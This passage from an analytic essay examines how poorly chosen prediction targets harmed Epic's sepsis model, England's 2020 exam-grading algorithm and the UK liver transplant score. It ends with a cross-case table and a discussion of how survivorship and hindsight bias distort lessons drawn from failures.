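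Early predictions are harder anyway because there is less data. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no information about clinicians' orders. Its AU-ROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So the shortage of early data probably accounts for much of the decline, and reliance on clinicians' actions for some of the rest. Epic's inputs included antibiotics, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the label from that of the inputs.

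Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems and found an AU-ROC of 0.80 to 0.90, even before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Epic had also changed the algorithm and let hospitals tune it to their own records, so this result can't be credited to the new label alone. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

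The new label also has gaps. It counts only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the consensus definition.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of COVID-19. The *Executive summary* from Ofqual, the exams regulator, says that students were to get the grade they would most likely have achieved. Ofqual also had to keep the overall distribution of grades similar to that of previous years. It assured schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) that the results would carry "the same currency".

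Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, the model used the ranking but not the grades. In simplified form, it calculated the share of students in a school who would get each grade in a subject:

share = past share + r × (share expected for this year's students − share expected for past students)

The expected shares came from students' earlier exam results, and r is the proportion of this year's students who had such results on record. For example, an invented chemistry class has 25 students, all with earlier results on record, at a school where nobody had recently earned an A*. If earlier results predict A*s for 4% of this year's students and 4% of past students, the formula gives 0 + 4% − 4% = 0, and no student can get an A*, however able. If the figure for this year's students is 8%, the formula gives 4%, or one A*, which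 goes to the student the teacher ranked first. A student's own earlier results affect their grade only by changing the class's share.

A school can receive the right number of each grade even when the grades go to the wrong students. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* reports measures of the model's accuracy, but Ofqual tested the model on students from 2019, whom no teacher had ranked. It ranked them by their actual exam marks instead, so the tests could not measure how much harm errors in teachers' rankings would do.

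Emails published by John Dickens in *Schools Week* (2021) include a warning, written before the results, that students would be judged on "their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit" and that improving schools would lose out. Ofqual had published a film and a factsheet about the model but withheld the precise details until results day, which made outside checks difficult.

Ofqual's grading model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers submitted. On 12 August, the day before the results came out, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2020) said that regulating public bodies' operational use of models was not its role, but two days later the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked it to review the grading models. Students protested, and Ofqual abandoned its model on 17 August. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), students received the higher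 of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

The following year, the Office for Statistics Regulation's official review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, found that regulators in all four UK nations had used broadly similar methods, combining teachers' judgments with students' or schools' earlier results. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review of the use of models* notes that regulators had to abandon the algorithms because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results. Since all four regulators had accepted a similar approach, the problem was probably not one team's oversight.

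### Five years of survival after a liver transplant

Since 2018, the British health service has used a Transplant Benefit Score to offer many of the livers it receives from deceased donors. The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one, but counts only the next five years:

score = expected survival within five years with a transplant − expected survival within five years without one

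The figures below are invented and treat each patient's survival as certain.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 4 years | 2 years |
| Survival with a transplant | 35 years | 15 years |
| Full benefit | 31 years | 13 years |
| Benefit within five years | 1 year | 3 years |

A younger patient can gain far more years of life from a liver transplant and still get a lower score than an older one. Most recipients survive for five years, so the score depends heavily on how soon a patient would die without a transplant. Younger patients often survive longer with the same degree of liver disease. In 2023 the Financial Times reported concerns that the score put them at a disadvantage.

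One practical reason for the five-year limit is that longer forecasts have to rely on data from patients who had transplants long ago, when treatment was different. A lifetime horizon would also mean more livers for younger patients, which many people would consider unfair to older ones. The health service published the five-year limit, but readers would have had to work through an example like this one to see what it meant for a 30-year-old.

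### Four questions for each case

The table asks the same questions about these three cases and the earlier ones. "Unclear" means that the public accounts don't settle the matter.

| Case and target | Was the gap known beforehand? | Was it written down? | Did anyone with authority review the system? | How was the gap found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic: billed sepsis | Yes, billing codes had a poor reputation | Unclear | Unclear | Outside researchers tested the model |
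| England: schools' grade distributions | Yes | Yes, in a warning | Yes, Ofqual | Students protested |
| UK livers: five-year survival | Unclear | Only the time limit | Yes, transplant specialists | Patients and doctors raised it |
| Care management: cost | Yes, among researchers | Yes, in earlier research | Unclear | Outside researchers compared equally ill patients |
| CarCorp: credit score above 500 | Partly | Unclear | The business team agreed to it | Nobody tested it, and low accuracy ended the project |
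| Coeliac disease: results of tests doctors had ordered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | A data scientist noticed before use |
| YouTube: watch time | Unclear | Only the target and reasons | Yes, managers | Unclear, but YouTube later added surveys |
| Facebook: emoji reactions | An employee warned early on | Yes | Unclear | Company data scientists studied the posts |
| Twitter: engagement | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Outside researchers asked users |
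| COMPAS: re-arrest | Partly | Only the definition | Unclear | Outside researchers studied police records |
| Allegheny County: new reports | Partly | Partly | Yes, ethics reviewers | Developers and call screeners, after launch |
| Universal Credit advances: refused payments | Unclear | Not in public documents | Yes, the department | The published assessment reveals it |
| GPT-4o: thumbs ratings | Yes, as a general risk | Unclear | Yes, before release | Staff saw the model's behaviour after release |
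| Canadian visas: past approvals | Unclear | Not in the public summary | Yes, a government research body | Outside critics raised it |
| Amsterdam: "worth investigating" | Partly, in objections to the project | Unclear | Yes, the city | The pilot revealed bias but did not test the target |

In nine of the 15 cases, somebody knew at least part of the problem beforehand or warned about it early. Eight systems had a review by someone with authority, but the reviewers often considered the method or the general ethics rather than the target. This does not necessarily mean that reviews rarely work.

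### Corrected targets leave no postmortem

A team that drops a bad target before launch has no failure to explain, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose 100 projects start with a bad target, and every project that launches with one leads to a postmortem. The two hypothetical cases below differ greatly in how well reviews work.

| | Effective reviews | Useless reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Bad targets reviewed | 90 | 64 |
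| Caught by the review | 72 | 0 |
| Reviewed but missed | 18 | 64 |
| Never reviewed | 10 | 36 |
| Share of failures that had a review | 18 / 28 ≈ 64% | 64 / 100 = 64% |

Reviews catch 80% of the bad targets they examine in the first scenario and none in the second, but the postmortems alone would show the same 64% in both. Telling the scenarios apart would require knowing how many bad targets reviewers had stopped, which companies seldom publish. The coeliac case is public only because the data scientist happened to take part in an interview study.

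Failures that nobody detects don't get postmortems either. The Michigan researchers had clinical records to compare with Epic's label. A visa office has no such records for people it wrongly refused, so a bad target there could go undetected for years.

### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people accounts of historical events. Those who were told an outcome judged it more likely than the others did.

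This hindsight bias affects the table's first column most. Large projects attract many warnings, and anyone who looks back after a failure can pick out the one that came true. The warning about exam grades is fairly strong evidence because it predates the results and describes the mechanism correctly. Wong's remark that billing codes were notoriously inaccurate is weaker evidence of what Epic's developers should have concluded, because Wong made it after finding that the model performed badly.

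Researchers could reduce the bias by giving reviewers old target records from both failed and successful projects, with the outcomes removed. If the reviewers objected to eight of ten targets that later failed and two of ten that worked well, their warnings would have been worth acting on. If they objected to eight of each, the warnings would not have helped anyone decide which projects to stop.
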